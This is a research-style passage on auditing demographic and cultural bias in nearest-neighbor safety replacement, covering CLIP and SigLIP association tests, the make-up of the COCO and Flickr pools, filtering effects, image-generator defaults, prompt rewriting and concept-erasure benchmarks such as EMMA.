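In 2025 Google released SigLIP 2, a family of encoders that succeeds SigLIP, its variant of CLIP. Google trained SigLIP 2 on data adjusted to reduce bias. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports results for representation bias, a measure of how strongly a model ties random objects to one gender (lower is better). For the large model at a resolution of 256 pixels, representation bias fell from 35.5 in SigLIP to 7.3 in SigLIP 2.

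The smaller models improved less. The base model at the same resolution went from 35.6 to 19.4, so an auditor has to test the exact version in use. SigLIP 2 also did better than SigLIP on most of the team's tests of cultural diversity. But a low score for associating gender with objects doesn't show whether the encoder associates crime with ethnicity or nudity with women, and the developers chose the measure themselves.

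Filtering training data by language can also bias an encoder. *No Filter* (2024) compared encoders trained only on images with English captions to encoders trained on image-caption pairs from around the world. One version translated all the captions into English, to separate the effect of training on images from more of the world from that of training on more languages. On image collections chosen for their geographic and economic range, the English-only filter reduced recognition most for scenes from poorer households and from outside the West. An encoder that recognizes such scenes poorly is also likely to be worse at finding close safe neighbors for them.

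### Religion, disability and other languages

The evidence on religion mostly concerns Islam. Both encoders in Steed and Caliskan's study placed photographs of Arab Muslims closer to unpleasant images than they placed photographs of other people (0.86 and 1.06). Wolfe and Caliskan report that other researchers found units in CLIP's image encoder that connect Muslims with terrorism. Similar associations appear in the training data. In LAION-400M, the topics most typical of Middle Eastern men include Islam, firearms and the military, while those most typical of White women include flowers and pregnancy. Steed and Caliskan's comparison of Christianity with Judaism, which used seven photographs for each, was not significant.

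Disability has received far less attention. Besides the inconclusive test with four photographs, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) describes an image generator that was asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting and showed her listening to one. Sexual orientation has received a little more attention. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP associated images representing homosexuality with words like "vulgar" and images representing heterosexuality with words like "blissful".

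*Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) describes a WEAT study of German word embeddings that found significant differences in pleasantness depending on the origin of a name. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) found that multilingual versions of CLIP link translations of a text to images in similar ways, but that accuracy differs greatly between languages and the pattern of errors depends on the race, gender and age of the people shown. The same unsafe request could therefore lead to content showing different people in German and in English. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested only in English, so their results don't show how common this is.

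### Do the scores predict what a search returns?

An association score would be of little use to an auditor if it had no bearing on which items come out on top. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested this with three models and six groups defined by race and gender. In one of their experiments, they took 1,000 portraits of Black women, partly made by blending photographs. For each portrait they calculated

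(mean similarity to 25 positive sentences − mean similarity to 25 negative ones) / standard deviation of all 50 similarities

Each sentence contained one word that people had rated for pleasantness. For each portrait, the model retrieved the 500 closest sentences from a pool of about 20,000, and the team averaged the ratings of the words in them. If portraits with a low association score also retrieve sentences with unpleasant words, the score predicts what the search returns.

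It did so well, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses that covered both picture-to-text and text-to-picture searches. Correlations tended to be higher for larger and more accurate models but lower for underrepresented groups, which makes an association test a less dependable guide for the people an auditor may be most worried about.

Both measures come from cosine similarities in the same embedding space, so the result may be partly circular. That weakens it as a basis for predicting, say, hiring decisions, but hardly matters here, because a nearest-neighbor replacement depends on the same similarities. A more serious limit is that the study averaged 500 results, while a replacement uses only the first. The top result varies more from one request to the next, so a bias that is clear in the average may not determine which result comes first.

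Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues review earlier studies of language models and of models for text and images, in which bias measured before fine-tuning corresponded poorly to behavior afterwards. SafeR-CLIP uses the original CLIP to find matches, then fine-tunes it for safety. Association scores for the original CLIP should therefore be informative about the matches, but they may no longer apply to the encoder after safety training.

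### The choice of words and the rules of the search

Critics have long objected that tests like these partly measure the tester's own choices. The most famous example comes from analogies. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", a program looks for the word closest to

doctor − man + woman

The title of a 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, made biased analogies from word embeddings famous. The standard program for completing these analogies can't return any of the three input words. Suppose the query is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", and "doctor" scores 0.92 while "nurse" scores 0.78. The program must skip "doctor" and return "nurse", and the reader concludes that the embedding makes women nurses. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue that such rules exaggerated some biases and may have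 hidden others or suggested ones that weren't there. They don't dispute that word embeddings contain human biases, but they consider other tests better suited to finding them.

WEAT has no such rule, because it averages over fixed lists and doesn't search for an answer. A substitution-based safety method, however, also excludes the input, because it is unsafe, and returns the best remaining candidate. The exclusion that distorted the analogy test is therefore part of how the real system works. If the closest item to "a nurse covered in blood" is excluded, the user gets the next closest, even if it is much further away and shows someone else. An auditor should copy the system's exclusions exactly and report each replacement's similarity to the input along with the person it shows.

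To measure how much the choice of words matters, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues replaced the usual pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures with ones that people had rated. The share of results that reached at least a small effect rose only from 67.9% to 70.2%, so the overall pattern held. In text-only tests, however, the variance of the results fell by a third, which means the older word lists had added considerable noise.

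Switching between text and pictures made a bigger difference. Younger people were associated more strongly with pleasantness than older people when text was compared with text, but less strongly when pictures were compared with pictures. The usual racial bias also reversed, on average, when pictures represented the groups and words represented the attributes. SafeR-CLIP matches captions with captions, while a search engine usually matches captions with pictures, so auditing each one requires a different version of the test.

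Fixed lists also can't reveal a bias that nobody thought to list. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who doesn't think to test for caste, and so misses a bias against certain Indian last names. Its method instead groups names by their embeddings and searches for words that separate the groups. It found racial, gender, religious and age biases without starting from a list of stereotypes. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, took the simpler approach of using a longer list, testing CLIP with 374 words covering ten types of bias. For a substitution method, the best list is the candidate pool itself, since the method can only choose captions from that pool.

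### Which associations could change the replacement

An auditor can test whether an association is strong enough to overturn a candidate's lead by using pairs of captions that differ in one identity word. Suppose the request "a thief running from a shop" has a similarity of 0.640 to "a man running down a street" and 0.615 to "a woman running down a street", a gap of 0.025. For the harmless request "a person running from a shop", the gap is 0.008, so the word "thief" adds 0.017 in favor of the man. If a differently worded caption about a woman would otherwise have led by 0.010, the association changes who appears.

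Gender is the attribute most likely to affect which safe neighbor is selected when a request doesn't specify it. CLIP's associations of jobs and roles with men or women are well documented and come from its training data. Everyday captions also often mention a man or a woman, so these associations can affect which caption is the closest match.

Associations between groups and unsafe content are especially important to check, because every request the method replaces contains such content. Crime is associated more with men and nudity more with women, so each could push thousands of replacements in the same direction. This may over-represent a group rather than erase it. If an encoder places Middle Eastern men close to weapons, a safe caption about a Middle Eastern man ranks higher among the possible replacements whenever someone requests a scene with a gun. Middle Eastern men would then appear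 more often than their share of the pool, as harmless replacements for gunmen. The training data make this plausible, but the evidence that ethnic associations carry over from the data to the encoder is still inconclusive.

The link between "American" and White people could matter when a system ranks pictures, for instance when a search engine replaces a violent picture of "an American family". It should matter less when captions are compared with captions, because it can't directly raise the rank of a caption that doesn't mention ethnicity. Associations with general pleasantness are a less likely source of bias than associations with crime or nudity, because the group they favor differs between text and pictures, and they would have little effect on a safe caption about a table or a street.

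The published tests are too few or too small to show whether encoders hold biased associations about disability, religions other than Islam, or most languages. Caption pairs take almost no effort to write and score, so an auditor can include "a man in a wheelchair" or "a Sikh man" without waiting for better studies.

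## Checking who is in the pool of safe replacements

A replacement can show only people who are in the pool, so an auditor has to find out who they are. For Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, which train on ViSU, they are the people in COCO. ShieldCLIP's dataset, ViSUv2, takes 165,000 of its safe pairs from COCO and 30,000 from Flickr30k. The operator of a search engine also needs an inventory of the engine's own images.

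### The people in COCO's photographs

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) has the most detailed count of the people in COCO. From the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set, the team kept the people who appeared large enough to judge, which left 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Three crowdworkers recorded each person's perceived gender, and skin color on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The team counted 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker.

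The annotators saw 47.4% of the people as male and 23.7% as female, and were unsure about most of the rest. They saw 61.0% as lighter-skinned and 8.1% as darker-skinned. A darker-skinned woman was the main person in only 226 of the 15,762 images, and lighter-skinned men were about 23 times as common. If the rest of COCO resembles the validation set, about 920 of ViSU's 165,000 safe captions are paired with a photograph of a darker-skinned woman.

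The people who appear in images also vary with the setting. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used *REVISE*, a tool for finding imbalances in image collections, and found that women in COCO appear more often indoors, in shops and restaurants, and near furniture and appliances, while men appear more often outdoors, with vehicles and sports equipment. People with lighter skin are more common in homes and hotels, and people with darker skin are more common in scenes of outdoor transportation. So an unsafe request set in a bedroom draws on a different group of people than one set on a street.

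Wang and colleagues also found that darker-skinned people tend to be smaller in the picture and further from its center. Women fill about 14% of the image on average, and men fill 27%. A small figure in the background probably has little influence on a photograph's embedding, so counting people may overstate how much these groups contribute as training targets.

### What the captions leave out

SafeR-CLIP finds matches by comparing captions, so the identity of the person in a photograph can affect the match only if the caption reveals it. Many captions don't reveal gender. An earlier team had labeled COCO images by searching their captions for "man" and "woman", leaving out images whose captions mentioned both. Zhao and colleagues compared those labels with their own annotations. Of the 10,780 images that their annotators labeled as one gender, the caption search had labeled 3,591 correctly,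 or a third. The share of captions that reveal gender is probably higher, since words like "boy" and "girl" reveal it too.

Captions hardly ever name ethnicity. COCO's annotators used a racial term for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black. Applying the 0.54% rate to the counts above, and treating darker-skinned people as Black, suggests that only about two dozen ViSU captions name a Black person's race.

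This matters for a request like "a Nigerian grandmother aiming a rifle". The pool may well contain a suitable photograph, but with a caption like "an old woman sitting on a bench". Caption matching can't distinguish it from a photograph of a white woman with the same caption. The ethnicity of the person in the replacement is therefore largely a matter of chance, and the odds depend on the mix of ethnicities in COCO's photographs of old women. An image search that compares the request with the photographs themselves could at least find the suitable one.

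Flickr30k's annotators also mentioned ethnicity unevenly. They used terms like "asian" or "black" much more often than "white" or "caucasian", according to an earlier study cited in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017). If a request specifies a white man, the pool may therefore have few captions that identify a man as white, although it has many photographs of white men. There seems to be no count of skin tones in Flickr30k comparable to COCO's, so an auditor of ShieldCLIP would have to make one.

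For each photograph, ViSUv2 also keeps just one of the five captions people wrote, chosen at random. If only one of the five mentions that a woman is wearing a sari, that detail has a 20% chance of reaching the pool.

A caption without ethnic terms can still hint at who is in the picture. Zhao and colleagues assembled 876 images by pairing photographs that were as similar as possible apart from the people's skin color. They trained a classifier to guess skin color from which of 100 common words, excluding racial terms, a caption contained. It scored 61.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The signal is weak, but it could trigger an encoder's ethnic associations even when no caption names a group.

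Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues treat the real pairs in ViSUv2 as "safe by construction", but Zhao and colleagues also found profane language, including racist, homophobic and sexist slurs, in 0.40% of the captions in COCO's training set. At that rate, 165,000 captions would include about 660 with profanity. Nearest-neighbor matching raises the risk from these captions, because the closest "safe" caption to a hateful request could be one that contains the same slur. Searching the pool for slurs takes little effort, and an auditor should do it first.

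### Where the photographs come from

There is less evidence on countries and cultures. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found too many images from North America and Europe in COCO, but it doesn't count COCO's images by country. COCO's photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the locations of Flickr photographs in general are indirect evidence. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes 4.2 million Flickr photographs with known locations. About 12.1% are from Asia, 4.2% from South America and 1.6% from Africa.

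A photograph's location also doesn't show whether a resident or a visitor took it. In a larger Flickr collection covering 196 countries, Wang and colleagues estimated that visitors took most of the photographs for around 47% of the countries. A pool could therefore contain many pictures from Kenya but few of Kenyans in everyday settings, such as a family at breakfast.

A bigger pool from the web wouldn't solve this. Basu and colleagues examined English captions in three web collections for 20 common things, such as houses and flags. Among captions that mentioned a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones. In the Spanish captions of one collection, South America's share was 26.4%. A developer who lacks photographs of Peruvian kitchens may therefore gain more from adding a modest number of photographs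 with Spanish captions than from adding millions more with English ones.

### How filtering thins a pool

A search engine's operator has to remove unsafe pictures from a collection before using it as a pool, and this filtering can remove more harmless pictures of some groups than of others. Leu and colleagues found that CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of web photographs of women and 0.7% of those of men. At those rates, filtering 10,000 harmless photographs of women and 10,000 of men would leave 8,150 of women and 9,930 of men, reducing the share of women from 50% to 45%. If the false flags are concentrated in photographs taken on beaches and in gyms, those parts of the pool would lose a much larger share of their photographs of women.

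OpenAI encountered this problem when it removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its classifiers to catch nearly all unsafe images, even though this meant flagging many safe ones. They removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less.

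If both words had been equally common at first, "woman" would make up 47.8% of their combined uses after filtering. The effect on pictures could be far larger. OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualized contexts and that its classifiers might also be biased.

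Its solution was to give more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had thinned out. It trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, then gave each remaining image x the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much in training. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would capture broad categories of affected images, since a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule. With the weights applied, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1% in either direction.

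This method corrects only the skew that the filter added, not any skew in the original data. It also doesn't apply directly to a nearest-neighbor pool, because weights change how much an image counts in training, while a nearest-neighbor search picks the closest candidate regardless of weight. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of image that the filter removed entirely.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this reduced the model's bias against generating women.

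Filters meant to improve quality can also shrink the pool. The makers of the LAION and DataComp datasets used CLIP to estimate how well each caption described its image, and discarded pairs whose cosine similarity was below a threshold. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million DataComp pairs that had already passed a separate filter for sexual and toxic content, and kept the top 30%. Their results therefore concern the quality filter alone.

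Hong and colleagues used commercial software to estimate the gender of the person in about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so men's share rose from about 59% to 62%. They call this exclusion amplification, because a group that was already underrepresented lost a larger share of its images. Captions with words like "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity terms, and data from non-Western websites passed less often than data from Western ones.

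The pattern didn't hold for every group. When the team sorted faces by their similarity to reference portraits, the filter removed images most often from the Asian group, less often from the White group, and least often from the Black group. The differences also don't prove that CLIP rejects people because of their identity, since some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions.

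Another result shows why it isn't enough to check women's share of the whole pool. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned men, while captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also mentioned women. A filter like this could remove most women from pictures of offices while barely changing their overall share.

### The inventory

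An auditor should therefore count people by group within each activity and setting. This invented pool of 800 photographs has equal numbers of women and men:

| Setting | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 170 | 90 |
| Street | 110 | 130 |
| Sports field | 60 | 180 |
| Hospital | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

The totals don't show that the pool has no men in hospitals. For an unsafe request about a male nurse, the method can only return a woman in a hospital or a man somewhere else. The gap also affects requests that don't mention gender. Suppose 30% of unsafe requests are set in hospitals, the method always finds a replacement in the right setting, and replacements in the other settings are half women and half men. Women then appear in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65% of the replacements, although they make up half the pool.

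Combining two genders, three age groups, seven ethnic groups and the 16 types of scene in REVISE gives 672 cells. ViSU's estimated 920 photographs of darker-skinned women would average only about 19 for each combination of age and scene. It is more practical to start with the activities and settings most common in unsafe requests, and to divide them further only where the counts are large enough.

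REVISE can label scenes automatically and runs on the auditor's own computer, but it needs labels for the people. Models can supply these labels for a large pool. To train their ethnicity classifier, Girrbach and colleagues kept a picture of a person only if three models agreed on the perceived group and the group matched a term in the caption. This reduces errors but favors people who look typical of a group, so an auditor should also have human annotators label a random sample that includes pictures the models couldn't agree on. Zhao and colleagues found that annotators contradicted each other most often about the gender of children, people with hidden faces, and people who don't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

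A random sample can't establish that the pool lacks a particular combination, such as a man in a hospital. If none of 1,000 sampled photographs shows one, a pool of 165,000 could still contain about 500. The auditor should search for the combination directly, using the same encoder and kind of comparison as the safety method. If that search finds nothing suitable, the method probably won't either, even if such a photograph exists.

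If the operator filters the pool, the auditor needs the counts from before and after filtering. Counting keywords in captions is a quick way to start. OpenAI counted a handful of words in hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes. But captions rarely name ethnicity, so a keyword count can miss a large loss of photographs of one ethnic group.

The inventory should also include how often the method uses each candidate, which for SafeR-CLIP comes from the recomputed matches. The report should give the share of all replacements that come from the most-used 1% of candidates, who appears in those candidates, and how many candidates are never used. If the pool has 40 photographs of darker-skinned women in kitchens, but hubs (candidates that are the nearest match for many unsafe items) are always closer matches, adding 40 similar photographs may not change which replacements the method picks.

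## Checking what image generators show in place of the request

An auditor has to measure the replacements separately from the image generator's defaults, which are what it shows when a prompt leaves something open. For example, the caption "a person sitting at a table" doesn't specify what the person looks like or where the table is.

### Early tests of Stable Diffusion

One of the best-known early studies is *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations, with prompts like "A photo of the face of a housekeeper". To label the faces, they averaged CLIP's embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, with one average for each group. They then gave each generated face the gender and race whose average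 was closest to its embedding.

This method classified every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as female. It classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of those actually working in the United States. It also classified most of the cooks as non-white and most of the chefs as white, although a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs are white.

The labeling rule may have made these results more extreme. A face that is only slightly closer to the white average counts fully as white, so a small but consistent lean toward that average can produce a figure of 99%. Bianchi and colleagues compared the pictures with the American workforce rather than with Stable Diffusion's training data, so their results show amplification only relative to the workforce. The training data may already have been more skewed than the workforce.

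The team also tested household objects. When the prompt named no place, 96% of kitchen pictures and 99% of front door pictures were closer to the North American average than to the Asian or African one. The prompt "a happy couple" produced only couples who appeared to be straight.

Stating an identity in the prompt didn't always make the image match it. When the prompt was "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin. So a replacement can keep the identity in the user's request and still produce a picture that doesn't match it, which an auditor who reads only the replacement text would miss.

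OpenAI had added measures against stereotypes to DALL·E, and the generator's pictures of occupations showed people with a range of skin tones. But the objects it drew by default still looked North American, and its happy couples appeared straight. Good results on occupations, which bias researchers have studied most, are therefore weak evidence about other subjects.

### Who "a person" is in newer generators

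Commercial generators have changed a lot since then, but their defaults can still be extreme. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that mean nearly the same thing. Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt, 3,200 in total, and software classified the perceived gender and race of the people in them.

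| Prompt (followed by "photorealistic") | GPT Image 1.5, share of men | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, share of men |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The two generators have opposite gender defaults, so an auditor can't assume that a result about gender from one holds for the other. GPT Image's output also depends strongly on wording. Suppose a safety method replaces "someone holding a gun" with "a person holding an umbrella". Neither text mentions gender, but if the figures for the bare prompts also hold for these scenes, changing "someone" to "a person" would raise the share of men from 27.5% to 63.7%. A nearest-neighbor method takes its wording from whichever caption matches, so it could cause many such shifts even if the encoder has no demographic associations.

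The two generators agreed far more on race. The software classified 96.9% of the people from GPT Image and 95.9% of those from Gemini as white, and it found no Black or Asian people among Gemini's 1,600. But the generators differed in skin tone, which these labels don't measure. On a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), Gemini's averages for the four prompts ranged from 4.2 to 5.1, while GPT Image's were around 3.5. Balestri suspects that makeup and warm lighting in pictures of women explain part of this gap. An auditor should record skin tone as well as perceived race, and look at some of the pictures before interpreting either.

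Open generators show a similar pattern for race. *BiasIG* (2026) compared eight of them, including SDXL and Stable Cascade. All except the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly balanced between women and men but did poorly on racial diversity. OpenAI has released newer image models since Balestri's test, so an auditor can use these figures to decide what to look for, but they can't replace a test of the current version.

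### American defaults

The same question arises for places. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used CLIP's image embeddings to compare pictures from five generators. Pictures from prompts that named no country were most similar to pictures of the United States, with an average proximity of 0.892. The figure for Kenya and Nigeria was 0.864, although the margins of error overlap.

This default matters whenever a replacement leaves out the setting. If a user asks for a violent scene at a Kenyan wedding and the nearest safe caption is "a group of people at a party", the generator is likely to show a party that looks American. The encoder may have contributed only by choosing a caption that names no country, which can easily happen when few captions in the pool name one.

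People disagree about what the default should be. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity, most participants objected to Western defaults. Some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs some default, as long as it isn't always Western, and participants suggested offering pictures from several cultures. An auditor can measure how far a generator's pictures lean toward one country, but someone still has to decide how much lean is acceptable.

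### What a silent rewrite adds

Many commercial systems have a language model rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it, usually without showing the user the rewrite. Of the practices in wide use, this is the closest to silently replacing a request. Earlier bias audits, including Luccioni and colleagues' *Stable Bias* (2023), examined only the finished pictures, so they couldn't show whether a stereotype came from the rewriting or from the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two sources.

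They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and made versions for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They then collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. To measure how much a place changes the rewriting, they calculated

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt when the user names no place, and e_c is its embedding when the user names place c. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL·E 3.

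Language could explain only part of this. The prompts without a place were in English, but so were those for the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and the United States still scored lower than all three. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Ohio.

The words the language models added are more worrying. In every system, prompts about Finland gained snow and pine trees, even when the topic was advertising or politics. Prompts about Mexico got sombreros and cacti, and those about Egypt got pyramids. For Swiss and Nordic places, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77 to 96% of the rewritten prompts.

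To test whether the rewriting changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten ones to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. Another model then described the pictures. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of Australia only in the pictures from rewritten prompts, and the same was true of pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, because the generators added some details, such as bindis, even without rewriting, while the rewriting added others, such as marigolds.

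This is strong evidence that replacing a prompt can introduce stereotypes that the generator wouldn't have added. It covers only four countries and one rewriting system, which wasn't meant to make prompts safer. The design is useful for auditing SPOT, which also uses a language model for its replacements. If the original prompt and the rewrite go to the same generator, any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the rewrite.

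In the same study, the prompts that DALL·E 3 and GPT Image still refused after five retries were disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries. A substitution method that relied on the same filters would replace such prompts more often than others.

### EMMA's test of erasure methods

Concept erasure changes the generator instead of the prompt. Most tests of it check whether the unwanted concept is gone and whether other concepts survive. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, also checked for gender and ethnic bias. They tested five methods:

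- Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) makes the generator treat the unwanted concept as blank text.
- Unified Concept Editing (UCE) maps unsafe concepts to blank text and other concepts to a more general one, such as "cat" to "animal".
- MACE maps every unsafe concept to "a person in a neutral and safe situation".
- Concept Ablation (CA) trains the generator to respond to the unwanted concept as it would to another chosen concept.
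- Forget-Me-Not (FMN) teaches the generator to ignore the unwanted word and has no replacement.

For the bias test, the team erased 45 concepts, seven of them unsafe: sexual content, violence, hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activity. They then gave the edited generators everyday prompts in matched versions, such as "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a woman" or "a man". There were 15 of these sets for gender and ten for ethnicity, with ten pictures per prompt. The score for gender is

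B = average over i of [sim(n_i, m_i) − sim(n_i, w_i)]

Here n_i is a picture from a neutral prompt, m_i and w_i are the matching pictures from the "man" and "woman" prompts, and sim is the similarity of two pictures. If a neutral picture has a similarity of 0.85 to the man and 0.80 to the woman, it contributes 0.05. A positive average means that pictures of "a person" look more like the pictures of men than those of women. For ethnicity, pictures of white people replace those of men, and pictures of Black or Asian people replace those of women.

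The table gives CLIP similarity scores for unsafe concepts. FMN has its own baseline because the team applied it to a later version of Stable Diffusion.

| Generator | Toward men over women | Toward white over Black people | Toward white over Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| With CA | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| With ESD | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
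| With UCE | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| With MACE | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| With FMN | −0.002 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

All four methods built on version 1.4 raised the gender score. The ethnicity scores moved in both directions, and FMN lowered all three.

Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but their results support this only for gender. Of ESD's ten ethnicity scores across the five domains, seven are lower than the unedited generator's and three are the same. The supplement to *EMMA* repeats the test with SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two pictures. By that measure, all ten of ESD's ethnicity scores and four of its five gender scores fell.

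The result for unsafe concepts also depends on the measure. With SSIM, the gender score rose for CA and MACE and fell for ESD and UCE. CA is the only method whose scores for gender and both ethnic comparisons rose under both measures.

The supplement also suggests that more training leads to more bias, because CA and ESD train longer than the other methods. In the table, however, ESD trained the longest and changed the gender score by only 0.002, while FMN, with a sixth as many training steps, changed it by 0.011 in the opposite direction. Comparing five methods that differ in many other ways can't establish that longer training increases bias.

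All these changes are small compared with the variation between pictures. Across the 12 sets of pictures whose similarities are listed in the supplement, the difference inside the formula's brackets has a standard deviation of about 0.09. If that is typical, an average over 150 pictures has a standard error of about 0.007, which is more than the largest increase in gender score (0.006). The true uncertainty could be smaller, because averaging over seven erased concepts makes the edited generators' scores less noisy. But the table gives no margins of error, so it is unclear which changes are real.

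The score can also change without a change in who appears. If erasing sexual content distorts pictures from "woman" prompts, those pictures become less similar to the neutral ones, and the score rises even if "a person" produces the same people as before. CLIP's associations could also affect the similarities, for example if it responds more strongly to a woman's presence than to a man's. Counting the women and men in the neutral pictures would have avoided both problems.

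EMMA differs most from a test of substitution in its prompts. Its bias test uses harmless requests, such as a person with an umbrella, so it measures how erasure affects images of other content. It doesn't measure who appears when someone asks for the erased content. Also, the methods whose targets are known replace that content with blank text or a fixed sentence, not the nearest safe neighbor.

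### Damage to related concepts

Later studies also found, as Bui and colleagues had, that erasing a concept damages closely related ones. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with SEE, a benchmark of 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". Before erasure, Stable Diffusion produced the objects that erasure was supposed to preserve 92% of the time. Afterwards the rate was between 53% and 67%, and lower for concepts closer to the erased one in CLIP's embedding space. For instance, after the team erased "blue couch", the generators could no longer make a blue chair.

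Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found similar damage with another benchmark, EraseBench. When they erased an object such as "cat", CLIP's recognition of lookalikes such as tigers fell from 85.0% to about 65% with four methods, but only to 82.7% with UCE.

This pattern could affect people too. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues found that CLIP associates women with sexual content, so "woman" may lie closer to "nudity" than "man" does. Erasing nudity would then damage ordinary pictures of women more than those of men. The rise in EMMA's gender scores would fit this explanation, but the scores are too uncertain to confirm it.

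EraseBench includes some concept pairs that would help test such effects. One test erases "kimono" and checks "hanbok", a traditional Korean garment, and another erases "bikini" and checks gymnastic clothing. Amara and colleagues report these sensitive concepts only in a combined score that mixes successful erasure with damage to neighbors, so their results don't show whether the model could still generate a hanbok after "kimono" was erased.

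SEE also found that a description can move from an erased object to the object beside it. When a prompt included "wooden bench" and "bird", erasing the bench produced a wooden bird. Such transfers appeared in 35% of pictures from the unedited generator and in 52 to 61% after erasure. If descriptions of people moved in the same way, erasing "soldier" from "a Nigerian soldier and a nurse" could turn the nurse Nigerian. This is a guess, because Saha and colleagues left people out of their benchmark.

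Nearest-neighbor replacement might cause less of this damage. The methods in these experiments mostly replaced the erased concept with blank text or something general, and Bui and colleagues found that replacing it with a closely related concept preserves other concepts better. But they measured this for objects, and a replacement that preserves images of spaniels may not preserve the variety of people shown.

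### Women in pictures after the removal of nudity

Nudity is the unsafe concept that researchers erase most often, and in Stable Diffusion it mostly means female nudity. With the risky prompts from I2P, Bui and colleagues detected exposed female breasts in more than 320 pictures, more than any other body part. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports 1,234 exposed body parts for the same generator, of which 391 were female breasts. (Another 330 were armpits, so a high count of exposed parts doesn't always mean nudity.)

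Erasure removes female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted nude female and male body parts before and after erasure, and the ratio of female to male parts fell with nearly every method. In an invented example, a method that cuts female parts from 300 to 60 and male parts from 60 to 30 removes 80% of the female parts but only half of the male ones, so the ratio falls from 5 to 2. Gong and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the generator's concept of nudity, which is skewed toward female bodies.

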